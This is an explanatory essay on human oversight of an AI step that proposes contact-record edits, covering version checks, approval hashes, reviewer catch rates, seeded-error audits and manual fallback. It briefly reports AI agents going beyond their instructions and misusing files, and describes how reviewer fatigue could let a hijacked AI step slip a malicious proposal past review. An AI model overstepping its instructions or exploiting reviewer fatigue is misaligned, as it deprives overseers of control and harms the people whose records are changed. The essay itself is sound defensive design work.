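Suppose the AI step reads contact 1042 at nine in the morning and proposes a York address. At eleven the bookkeeper phones to say she has moved to Hull, and a colleague enters the Hull address. At two the reviewer, looking at a preview made before the call, approves the York address. If the apply step writes the proposed address without rechecking the record, it replaces a correct address with an outdated one, and the database returns no error.

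Programmers call this a gap between check and use. A quicker review makes it smaller, but closing it requires the check and the write to happen together. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the reader saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, then deletes the bucket. Applying the plan fails because the bucket no longer exists. That failure is obvious, but contact 1042 still exists after the phone call, so nothing would stop the write from replacing Hull with York.

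The record version prevents this. A trigger raises it by one at every edit, including edits through the staff web form, so the colleague's change takes contact 1042 from version 7 to version 8. The apply step then makes its update conditional on the version that the reviewer saw:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE contacts
SET address = 'York'
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 7;

-- If the database reports one changed row:
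UPDATE proposals SET status = 'applied'
WHERE id = 3187;

-- If it reports none:
UPDATE proposals SET status = 'needs fresh review'
WHERE id = 3187;

COMMIT;
```

The apply step runs only one of the two updates to `proposals`. Here, no contact has both the number 1042 and version 7, so the database changes no contact and the proposal goes back for review, where somebody will see the Hull address. The same happens if a colleague has deleted the contact.

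The version check has to be part of the update command. If the apply step read the version with one command and wrote the address with another, a colleague could save an edit between them. With a single command, PostgreSQL locks the row while it makes the change. If the colleague's edit is already in progress, the update waits for it to finish and, under the default settings, rechecks the version number against the updated row.

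Kubernetes uses a similar check. A client that replaces an object sends back the version it read, and the server returns "409 Conflict" if that version is out of date. The client is responsible for retrying. A program that adds one to a counter should read the new value and repeat the addition. In the contact workflow, a stale proposal needs a new decision. Retrying automatically would be a serious mistake, because the apply step would fetch version 8, attach the old approval to it and overwrite Hull after all.

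A version check can also reject a harmless change. If the colleague had only corrected the bookkeeper's phone number, the contact would still have moved to version 8. The apply step could instead check that the address is still the Leeds one, and Kubernetes supports such conditions on individual values. Fewer proposals would come back, but this test would miss important changes elsewhere in the record, such as a note that the bookkeeper no longer works for the supplier. At 200 proposals a day the version check is practical, because even if 5% came back, reviewing them would take only ten extra minutes.

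Each contact should have its own version number. If the contact file had one version number for all 40,000 records, applying the first of the day's proposals would make the other 199 stale. Terraform versions its state as a whole. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that each snapshot of the state has a serial number, and that Terraform rejects a saved plan unless the plan's serial number matches the latest one. The user who opened the thread had two workflows sharing a configuration, and reported that a plan could count as stale even when the content of the state had not changed.

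Terraform's check also compares the plan with Terraform's own stored state, so it missed the deleted bucket in the tutorial. The reader had deleted the bucket outside Terraform, and the stored state still listed it. A contact file has the same weakness if an overnight import, to save time, switches off the trigger that updates versions. The import then changes addresses without changing their versions, so every waiting proposal still looks current.

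### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

A version check protects against changes to the contact, but the proposal can also change after approval. Suppose the reviewer approves proposal 3187, and the queue records only that 3187 is approved. If the AI step can still edit the proposal, it can replace York with any other address, and the apply step will write that address under the reviewer's name.

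The simplest defence is to make proposals permanent once the AI step has submitted them, so that a correction becomes a new proposal with a new number. A hash, the short fingerprint that GitHub also uses to detect edited settings, adds a check that the apply step can make for itself. When the reviewer approves, the system calculates

approved hash = SHA-256(proposal number, record, field, current value, proposed value, version, evidence, expiry)

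and stores it with the approval. SHA-256 is a standard function that produces a completely different result if even one character of its input changes. Before writing, the apply step repeats the calculation on the proposal in front of it and stops if the two results differ. The program has to arrange the fields in the same order and format each time, since an extra space would also change the hash. It should include a hash of the letter itself as well as the link, because someone could replace the file behind the link.

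The hash can't protect against changes by the AI step if that step can write to the table of approvals, because it could store a new hash to match its new address. The reviewer's screen must also show the same content that the system hashes, or the hash will cover something other than what the reviewer approved. If the reviewer changes the proposed address to a different street in York, the approval must cover the amended text.

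Terraform can instead save the whole plan to a file. An engineer inspects the file and passes it to the apply command, which carries out the listed actions without asking for approval. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that engineers cannot add planning options when applying a saved plan, because the file already contains the final decisions. Without a saved file, the apply command makes a new plan and normally asks for approval. With the automatic-approval option, it applies the new plan without asking, even if that plan differs from an earlier preview.

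Terraform treats passing the file as approval, so it cannot check whether anybody read it. An organisation that copies the method has to control who can start the apply step and record who approved which file. HashiCorp warns that a saved plan contains sensitive values in readable form, even those that Terraform hides on the screen. A stored batch of contact proposals would likewise hold old and new addresses for 200 people, so it should follow the same access and deletion rules as the contact file.

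### Batches that fail partway

Suppose the reviewers approve all 200 of a day's proposals, but the apply step writes only 193. Of the other seven, four are for contacts that have changed since the review, two break a database rule, and one is interrupted when the connection drops. The organisation must then decide whether to keep the 193 changes.

For corrections to unrelated addresses, it is better to apply each proposal in its own PostgreSQL transaction. If the whole batch were one transaction, the first failure would cancel everything, and one stale record would hold up 199 good corrections. All the steps of a duplicate merge, however, belong in one transaction. Otherwise, the apply step could move a supplier's invoices to the surviving contact and then fail to remove the duplicate, leaving the file in a state that nobody approved.

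Some systems don't offer all-or-nothing changes. Kubernetes has no transaction that covers several objects, and its clients send a series of single requests. Terraform doesn't automatically reverse a plan that fails halfway. It records the changes it completed, and the engineer fixes the cause and makes a new plan. GitHub's specification lets the remaining operations continue when one fails and requires a report of the results for each type. An apply step for contacts should report the result of each proposal, because a reviewer can't tell from "193 of 200 succeeded" which seven to check.

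The dropped connection is the hardest case. The database may have committed the change just before the connection failed, or cancelled it, and the apply step received no response to show which. Retrying is safe if a second attempt has no further effect, a property called idempotency. GitHub classes adding a label as idempotent, since an issue that already has the label stays the same. Creating an issue or posting a comment is not idempotent, so if a job creates three of five issues and then crashes, a simple rerun could create the first three again.

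A refused request is easier to handle than one that gets no response, because the refused request is known to have changed nothing. When GitHub's API rejects a request because there have been too many, the specification requires the job to wait 60 seconds before trying again, then 120, then 240, and then report failure.

Writing York twice may seem harmless too, but a colleague could enter Hull between the two attempts. The version check would stop the second write, since the first one took the contact to version 8. However, the apply step would then find no contact at version 7 and send a proposal it had already applied back for fresh review. To avoid this, it can begin the earlier transaction with one more command:

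```sql
SELECT status FROM proposals
WHERE id = 3187
FOR UPDATE;
```

The apply step reads the proposal's status, locks its row until the transaction ends, and continues only if the status is still "approved". The new address, the status "applied" and the log entry with the prior value are saved in the same commit, so the database can't keep one without the others. If the connection drops, a retry makes the change only if the first attempt didn't commit, because otherwise the status is already "applied". Two copies of the apply step running by accident can't both write, because the second has to wait for the lock and then reads the new status.

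The operators can therefore rerun the whole batch after the failure. The 193 finished proposals stay as they are, the four stale ones wait for a reviewer, and the one with the lost connection gets a definite result. The two that broke a database rule will fail again until somebody corrects them, so the apply step should mark them as failed and leave them out of later attempts.

Sending a letter can't be part of a database transaction. If the organisation writes to each contact to confirm a new address, the apply step should add the letter to a list, labelled with the proposal number, in the same transaction that changes the address. A separate mailing program should then work through the list, using the labels to skip letters it has already recorded as sent. The program could still crash after sending a letter and before recording it, and the contact would then receive two. Some mail and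 payment services accept such a label with each request and ignore repeats, which is worth checking before an apply step triggers anything more costly than a letter.

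## How well people catch wrong proposals

A matching hash shows that the apply step wrote the address the reviewer approved, but not whether the reviewer noticed that the letter was two years old.

Let *d* be the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. The AI step in the contact example makes 40 wrong proposals a week, so

wrong writes per week = 40 × (1 − *d*)

| Share caught (*d*) | Wrong writes a week | Wrong writes in fifty weeks | Share of applied changes that are wrong |
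|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.136 | about 35 | about 1,730 | 3.5% |

The last column assumes that reviewers approve all 960 correct proposals. The rates 0.9 and 0.5 are illustrations, but 0.136 comes from an Anthropic experiment. At that rate, review hardly protects the contact file, since 4% of proposals are wrong before review.

An organisation can't work out its catch rate from its approval rate. In the example, perfect reviewers would approve 96% of the proposals, and reviewers who read nothing would approve 100%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click by reflex. That may be right, but careful users would also approve 97% if 3% of the prompts deserved a refusal. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of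 the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests they pay more attention to plans, though people also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

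Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect who reached the later prompts, because people who click quickly probably get through more of them.

Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) decides. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had little reason to protect the files because they weren't working on their own projects, and a shell command is harder to judge than an address correction with the letter beside it. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast for the contact file, but it shows that people who are paid to review and know they are being watched can still miss most of the commands they should stop.

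In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

People did better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, but the rate varied widely between actions. 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of them may have wanted the phone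 call. Whether an address is wrong depends less on personal preference, but a wrong address is also easier to miss when it looks helpful.

### Errors in medical drafts

The work of doctors who check AI-written drafts is more like correcting a contact record than the work of testers who approve shell commands. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at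 least one reply containing an error. At a catch rate of 30%, the contact file would receive 28 wrong addresses a week.

Other clinical results are better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented entry, for a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, which means they caught nearly nine in ten. Speech recognition is a favourable case because reviewers can check the notes against the recording or the speaker's memory, whereas the reviewer of a York address has only the letter that the AI step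 has already read.

According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The problem is worse in the contact workflow. If the AI step misses a supplier's change of address, it makes no proposal for reviewers to reject, so the catch rate does not include the error.

Seeing a suggestion can also make people worse at a task they would otherwise do well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.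 Contact reviewers build up the same trust every day, because 24 out of 25 proposals are right.

By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care in which some specialists' patients had first used an AI assistant. The trial's analysis could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the AI's help from notes by those who didn't, which counts against wholesale copying. But the comparison gives no catch rate, because it looked for signs of copying, not for known errors that the physicians had missed.

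### Habit and fatigue

Reviewers of AI-written code approve more of it as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews, ordered chronologically, to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

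Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved during those months, approving more of their work would be sensible. The researchers think habit is the more likely explanation, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also needs fewer comments, so this pattern fits either explanation.

They suggest rotating reviewers and having somebody else inspect long runs of approvals. In the contact example, 4% of proposals are wrong, so the chance that 25 in a row are all correct is 0.96²⁵, or 36%, and a run of 25 approvals is unremarkable. Each reviewer checks 100 proposals a day, and the chance that all 100 are correct is 1.7%. A reviewer who approves everything for a day has therefore probably missed an error, and one who does so for a week almost certainly has.

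Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from AI agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing themselves. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That helps users of coding agents, who see such requests among many harmless ones. Every contact proposal is a request to write, so the type of request doesn't show users which proposals need a closer look.

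If fatigue lowers the catch rate, sending more items to a reviewer could let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent and an invented reviewer whose reliability *r* depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, then its catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With *C* = 25, the rate is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th. In that simulation, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and still let 42% of dangerous actions through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% through.

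In the contact example, two reviewers each check 100 proposals a day. The formula gives them an average catch rate of 76% if *C* is 50 and 56% if *C* is 25, which would mean about 10 and 18 wrong writes a week, respectively. These numbers depend entirely on a curve that Turan chose and did not fit to real people, as does the result that more review can be less safe. The formula also has no term for rest. Splitting each reviewer's day into four sessions of 25 proposals would take almost no extra effort and might help, though none of these studies tested breaks.

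Turan points out that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer who saw 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. The cap of 250 proposals a day therefore also limits how much a hijacked AI step can tire the reviewers before it submits a malicious proposal.

### What the reviewer sees

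An attentive reviewer can still approve a wrong proposal if the screen shows the command the AI proposes to run but not what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports include only cases that somebody noticed and published, so the counts don't show how often these problems occur.

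A reviewer can see the effect of an address change from the proposal itself, which contains the old and new values. For a command such as "Merge contacts 1042 and 2219", the reviewer needs the dry run to see which phone number survives and which invoices move. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes aside, lists the files added, altered or deleted, and waits for the user to accept or discard them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and a person could still reject the changes in the other three. The test didn't measure whether people would reject them.

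In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch wrong proposals. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

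Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, using one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
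| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but left the reviewer to decide whether that was allowed. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the log. The plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 on each screen. Most of the improvement in the table came from giving people the facts.

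For the contact file, this supports showing the old address, the new address and the relevant part of the letter on one screen, with the letter's date. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently help and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. Hossain and colleagues warn that their own consequence statement could mislead the reviewer if it is confident but incorrect, and they link every claim in it to the events behind it.

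Evidence takes time to read, and it makes people refuse more good requests. Reviewers in the contact example have 720 minutes a day, so they could double their time per proposal to two minutes and still use only 400. Refusing good requests is the bigger problem. If reviewers turned down 14.2% of correct proposals, as people using the fourth screen did, they would reject 136 good corrections a week. Redoing those by hand at six minutes each would take 816 minutes, more than a full day's work for both reviewers. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who expect half of all requests to be bad are likely to be more suspicious than people who expect one in 25.

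### Sending fewer proposals to people

Reviewing fewer proposals saves attention, but any wrong proposal that skips review goes straight into the file. If the organisation exempts high-confidence proposals, as in the earlier example, reviewers see only 25 of the week's 40 errors. If they would have caught half of the errors when checking everything, 20 wrong writes would have resulted. For the exemption to reduce that number, they must catch more than 20 of the 25, which means raising their catch rate from 50% to over 80%. If their catch rate was already 62.5% or higher, the exemption can't reduce wrong writes even if they catch all 25.

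Yan's results give little reason to expect that people will catch more overreaching actions when they have fewer actions to review. In a second version of the study, a model handled eight of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every action. In a third version, people set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but people blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anybody, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for people who review all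 day.

A safer way to shorten the queue is to have a program reject proposals that are certainly bad. It can check whether the postcode exists and whether the new address appears in the letter. Unlike exempting high-confidence proposals from review, this lets no proposal reach the file unreviewed. But the remaining errors will be harder to spot, so the reviewers' catch rate may fall even though fewer wrong addresses reach the file.

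### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Another approach is to hide the proposed address until the reviewer has read the letter and typed the address it gives and the date it was written. If the proposal matches what the reviewer typed, the change goes ahead. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing, and Hossain and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that it can reduce overreliance on AI. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in the medical education review, suggests why it might help, since wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without any advice.

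Typing the address first gives up much of the time the AI step saves. If it took three minutes per proposal, 200 proposals would take 600 of the day's 720 minutes. If reviewers typed first for one proposal in five and gave the rest the ordinary one-minute review, the total would be 280 minutes. Merges and changes to suppliers with large invoices are the obvious candidates. Typing first can't help when the evidence is wrong, because a reviewer who reads an undated letter from York will type York.

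### A second reviewer

If two people reviewed every proposal and missed errors independently, a share of (1 − *d*)² would get past both. Adding the second reviewer would cut wrong writes from 20 a week to 10 at a catch rate of 50%, but only from about 35 to 30 at 13.6%. The second review would take up to another 200 minutes a day.

Reviewers' misses are rarely independent. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The testers therefore caught 137 of the 937 commands the classifier caught (14.6%), but only six of the 116 it missed (5.2%). Commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Two people reading the same misleading letter will often make the same mistake, so a second contact reviewer would probably stop fewer errors than the formula suggests. Hiding the first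 reviewer's decision at least prevents the second from copying it.

The second reviewer could also be a model, which doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. To keep the agent's messages from leading the classifier to a bad decision, Anthropic shows it only the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions. A checker for the contact file should likewise see the letter and the proposed change, but not the AI step's reason for it. The checker may still misread an ambiguous letter the same way the AI step does, particularly if both use the same model, so it works better as an addition to human review than as a replacement.

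### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The studies give catch rates from 14% to nearly 90%, depending on the task, the screen and the people. An organisation can't safely borrow any of them, but it can measure its own with seeded errors:

estimated *d* = seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors reviewed

Suppose the organisation adds two seeded errors each working day for ten weeks, 100 in all, and the reviewers catch 60. The estimated catch rate is 0.6, which implies 16 wrong writes a week from the AI step's own errors. A hundred seeded errors give only a rough estimate, and splitting them by reviewer and type of error would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison.

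Seeds have to be rare so that reviewers don't change how they work. Two a day raise the share of wrong proposals from 4% to about 5%, which nobody is likely to notice. Fifty a day would give a result within two days but raise the share to 23%, and reviewers would soon start looking for mistakes they would normally miss. The physicians in the patient-message study faced a similar share, four drafts in 18, and might have caught even fewer in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

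The wrong proposals used in a test also have to resemble the AI step's real errors. Proposals that reviewers rejected in the past are a convenient source, but a test made only from those will overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because someone has already caught each one. The test should also include errors that got through and surfaced later, for example when the post office returned a letter. A useful set might contain an address taken from an old letter, an address belonging to another person at the same firm, a correct address attached to the wrong contact, and a house number with two digits swapped.

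A seeded error that reaches the contact file does the same harm as a real one. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text on the screen. In the contact workflow, the operators should keep a list of the seeded errors that neither the reviewers nor the AI step can read, and the apply step should check every approved proposal against it. If a proposal is on the list, the apply step should record the miss and write nothing to the file. The operators should test this on a copy of the file first, because a fault in this check would put wrong addresses into real records under a reviewer's name.

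Reviewers should know that the organisation seeds errors, but not which proposals contain them or when they appear. A seeded error counts as caught if the reviewer rejects the proposal or corrects it to the right address, but not if the reviewer fixes a spelling mistake and leaves the wrong street. Recording how many proposals the reviewer had already seen in that session also helps. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors in their first 25 proposals and 40% after their 75th, shorter sessions are a better remedy than a new screen.

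If managers punish reviewers for missing wrong proposals planted as tests, the reviewers will soon reject anything doubtful. The catch rate would then look excellent, but staff would have a growing backlog of correct changes to redo by hand. Someone also has to check a sample of rejected proposals to detect this.

The alternative to seeding is to audit changes that reviewers have approved. At a catch rate of 50%, when 2% of applied changes are wrong, checking 50 a week by hand would take 300 minutes and find one error on average, so it is a slow way to estimate a rate. But an audit finds the AI step's real mistakes, including types nobody thought to seed, and these can be added to the next set of seeds.

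## Working by hand when the AI step is stopped

Suppose an audit finds that half of yesterday's approved addresses are wrong, or the company that hosts the model has an outage. People then have to either take over the doubtful items while the AI step handles the rest, or stop the AI step and run the whole process by hand.

| | Sending a doubtful item to a person | Running the process without AI |
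|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The letter has no date, two contacts share a name, or a program can't find the proposed address in the letter | The model is unavailable, rejections pass a fixed limit, or someone finds a write credential within the AI step's reach |
| Who may invoke it | A program or any reviewer | Any reviewer or the administrator on duty, without asking first |
| Proposals already queued | The doubtful one waits for a person and the rest continue | The apply step holds all of them, including approved ones |
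| Tools that remain | All of them, including the AI's proposal | The contact file, the letters, the staff web form, the log and the postcode check |
| How the AI step returns | It never stopped | A named manager restarts it after comparing its proposals with work done by hand |

A doubtful item takes six minutes to process by hand, instead of one minute to review. If *x* of the day's 200 items are doubtful, the reviewers need 6*x* + (200 − *x*) minutes. They have 720 minutes, so they can handle up to 104 doubtful items a day. Above that, work piles up even though the AI step is still running.

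Anyone on duty should be able to stop the AI step, because a needless stop does little harm. During a one-hour stop, about 33 items arrive and the two reviewers finish 20 by hand. The other 13 take 13 minutes to review once the AI step is running again. A mistaken restart can put wrong addresses in the file, so a named manager should decide when to restart. *EHR Downtime*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, likewise advises hospital staff to know who declares that the electronic health record (EHR) is down and how they will hear about it.

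### A trigger that people can count

If the plan says to stop the AI step "when it seems unreliable", staff may lose time arguing about whether it is. Claude Code has a more explicit rule. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Users can't change either limit. The total accumulates over the session and resets only when it triggers a fallback. A single block changes little because Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, as Anthropic noted when it made auto mode the default.

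This fallback replaces only the classifier. The model still writes the commands, so the user isn't working without AI. The fallback also ends as soon as the user approves the prompted action. That condition would be too easy to meet for the contact file, because an AI step that gets 30% of addresses wrong still has a 70% chance of getting the next one right.

Some Claude Code runs have no user to ask. When one of these runs reaches a limit, the blocked action isn't carried out, but the run continues. If an organisation's AI step works overnight, its trigger should stop the run automatically. Otherwise, reviewers may arrive to find a queue full of bad proposals.

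The same two limits could work for the contact file if they counted rejected proposals, with 20 as the daily total. Suppose reviewers reject every wrong proposal and nothing else. At the usual 4% error rate, three rejections in a row would happen about three times a year, which is a tolerable number of false alarms. If a faulty prompt raised the error rate to 30%, three in a row would occur after about 50 proposals on average. At 10%, it would take about 1,100 proposals, more than a week's work. The daily total works better in that case, because 10% of a day's 200 proposals is 20, so the AI step would reach the limit on about half the days.

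This trigger would be much weaker if reviewers caught only half of the errors. An error rate of 10% would then produce ten rejections a day, and the daily total would hardly ever reach 20. The organisation therefore needs other triggers that don't depend on how many errors reviewers catch, such as the number of letters the post office returns. It should also let staff stop the AI step when something looks wrong, even if they can't yet say what.

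### Stopping writes by default

Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier gives no verdict, for instance because the answer is unreadable. The apply step should likewise write the AI step's proposals only while a database setting is "on", and hold them if the setting has any other value or can't be read. An apply step that waited for a stop message would keep writing if the message got lost.

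Wrongly holding a proposal is usually safer than wrongly applying one. If the York correction waits until tomorrow, the file still has the Leeds address and nobody has lost any information. If the apply step writes a wrong address, someone has to notice the error before restoring the old one, and a letter may go to the wrong address in the meantime.

Staff still need to make changes while the AI step is stopped. They should enter their corrections in the same queue, so that the apply step still checks record versions and saves prior values. If they suspect the apply step itself is faulty, they can use the web form, but they should first write down the address they are replacing.

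How operators should handle the held proposals depends on why somebody stopped the AI step. An outage doesn't make the existing proposals any worse, so reviewers can work through them at one minute each. After a faulty prompt, operators should withdraw every proposal that the log links to that prompt, even if a reviewer has approved it. Claude Code is similarly cautious when the user changes modes while the classifier is deciding. If the classifier wouldn't have run in the new mode, Claude Code discards the verdict, then asks the user or denies the action.

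Some proposals will expire during the stoppage because the five-day limit still applies. Others will fail the version check because staff have already corrected the records by hand.

Holding a change can also do harm. Davis writes in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* that about 13.2% of the safety reports in a study of hospital record downtime stemmed from a general delay in care. Most address corrections can wait a few days, but a few changes can't. A contact may have moved to escape a violent partner, and the next letter would go to the old address. Or a supplier may report, on the day of a payment run, that a fraudster controls its old bank account. Staff should handle such items by hand immediately, and hold the letter or payment if they can't finish in time. Neither case justifies letting the AI step's proposals through unchecked. But somebody has to sort the incoming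 letters by urgency, which staff may have left to the AI step for months.

### The backlog after three days

Doing all the work by hand requires

200 items × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 staff-hours a day

Two reviewers supply 12 staff-hours a day, enough to process 120 items by hand. The other 80 items each day wait, so a three-day stoppage leaves a backlog of 240. With two trained colleagues to help, the organisation would have 24 staff-hours a day, enough to prevent a backlog.

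CRICO advises hospital staff to have colleagues check orders and calculations done by hand, where appropriate. If a one-minute check brought the time per contact item to seven minutes, the reviewers would finish about 103 items a day and have a backlog of about 290 after three days.

Once the AI step is running again, reviewing the day's 200 new proposals leaves 520 minutes for the 240 old items.

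| | Clearing 240 items by hand | Clearing them through the restored AI step |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1,440 minutes (24 hours) | 240 minutes (4 hours) |
| Days to clear, using spare time | Nearly three | Less than half of one |
| Wrong values that enter the file | Depends on how often people make mistakes | About five, if the AI step is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers catch half |

Using the AI step saves 20 staff-hours, but the table doesn't account for the cap of 250 proposals a day. A day with 200 new proposals and 240 old ones would exceed the cap, and the apply step would reject the whole batch. Staying within the cap leaves room for only 50 old items a day, so clearing them would take five days, longer than doing it by hand. The operators could raise the cap to 450 for one day, but each reviewer would then check 220 proposals instead of 100, and tired reviewers may miss more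 errors. Raising the cap to 320 for two days is probably a better compromise.

If the AI step has a 4% error rate and reviewers catch half of its errors, about 2% of changes are still wrong after review. Working by hand produces fewer wrong values if people make mistakes in less than about 2% of items. After an ordinary outage, the time saved by giving the backlog to the AI step is probably worth a few extra errors. After a stoppage caused by bad proposals, operators can't assume the error rate is back to 4%, so they need to test the AI step before giving it the backlog.

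### Bringing the AI step back

After fixing the fault, the operators can run the AI step in shadow mode, in which it makes proposals that nobody uses. People continue to do the work by hand, and someone compares their results with the proposals. This is safe but slow, and the backlog grows by 80 items each day. A five-day comparison after the three-day stoppage would raise the backlog from 240 items to 640.

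A quicker comparison uses the 360 items that staff finished by hand during the stoppage. The operators give the AI step the same letters and a copy of the contact file with the prior values restored. Otherwise the addresses would already be correct and the AI step would have nothing to propose. Where its proposal differs from the staff's correction, someone checks the letter, since the staff member may have made the mistake.

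About 14 of the 360 proposals would be wrong at the usual 4% error rate, and about 29 at twice that rate. The manager could set the limit at 22 wrong proposals, because an AI step working normally would rarely exceed it by chance. The comparison is less reliable if staff did the urgent or easy items first, because the remaining 240 may be harder.

The manager may also want to restart the AI step at a lower volume. If it handled only 50 items a day, the reviewers would need 50 minutes for those and 900 for the rest. That is more than the 720 minutes they have, so the backlog would keep growing. At 100 items a day they would need 700 minutes, so about 100 is the lowest useful volume.

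### Whether people keep the skill

The backlog calculation assumes that people still take six minutes to process an item by hand after months of approving AI proposals. If they now take eight minutes, they finish 90 items a day and the three-day backlog is 330 items.

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen, then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in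 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

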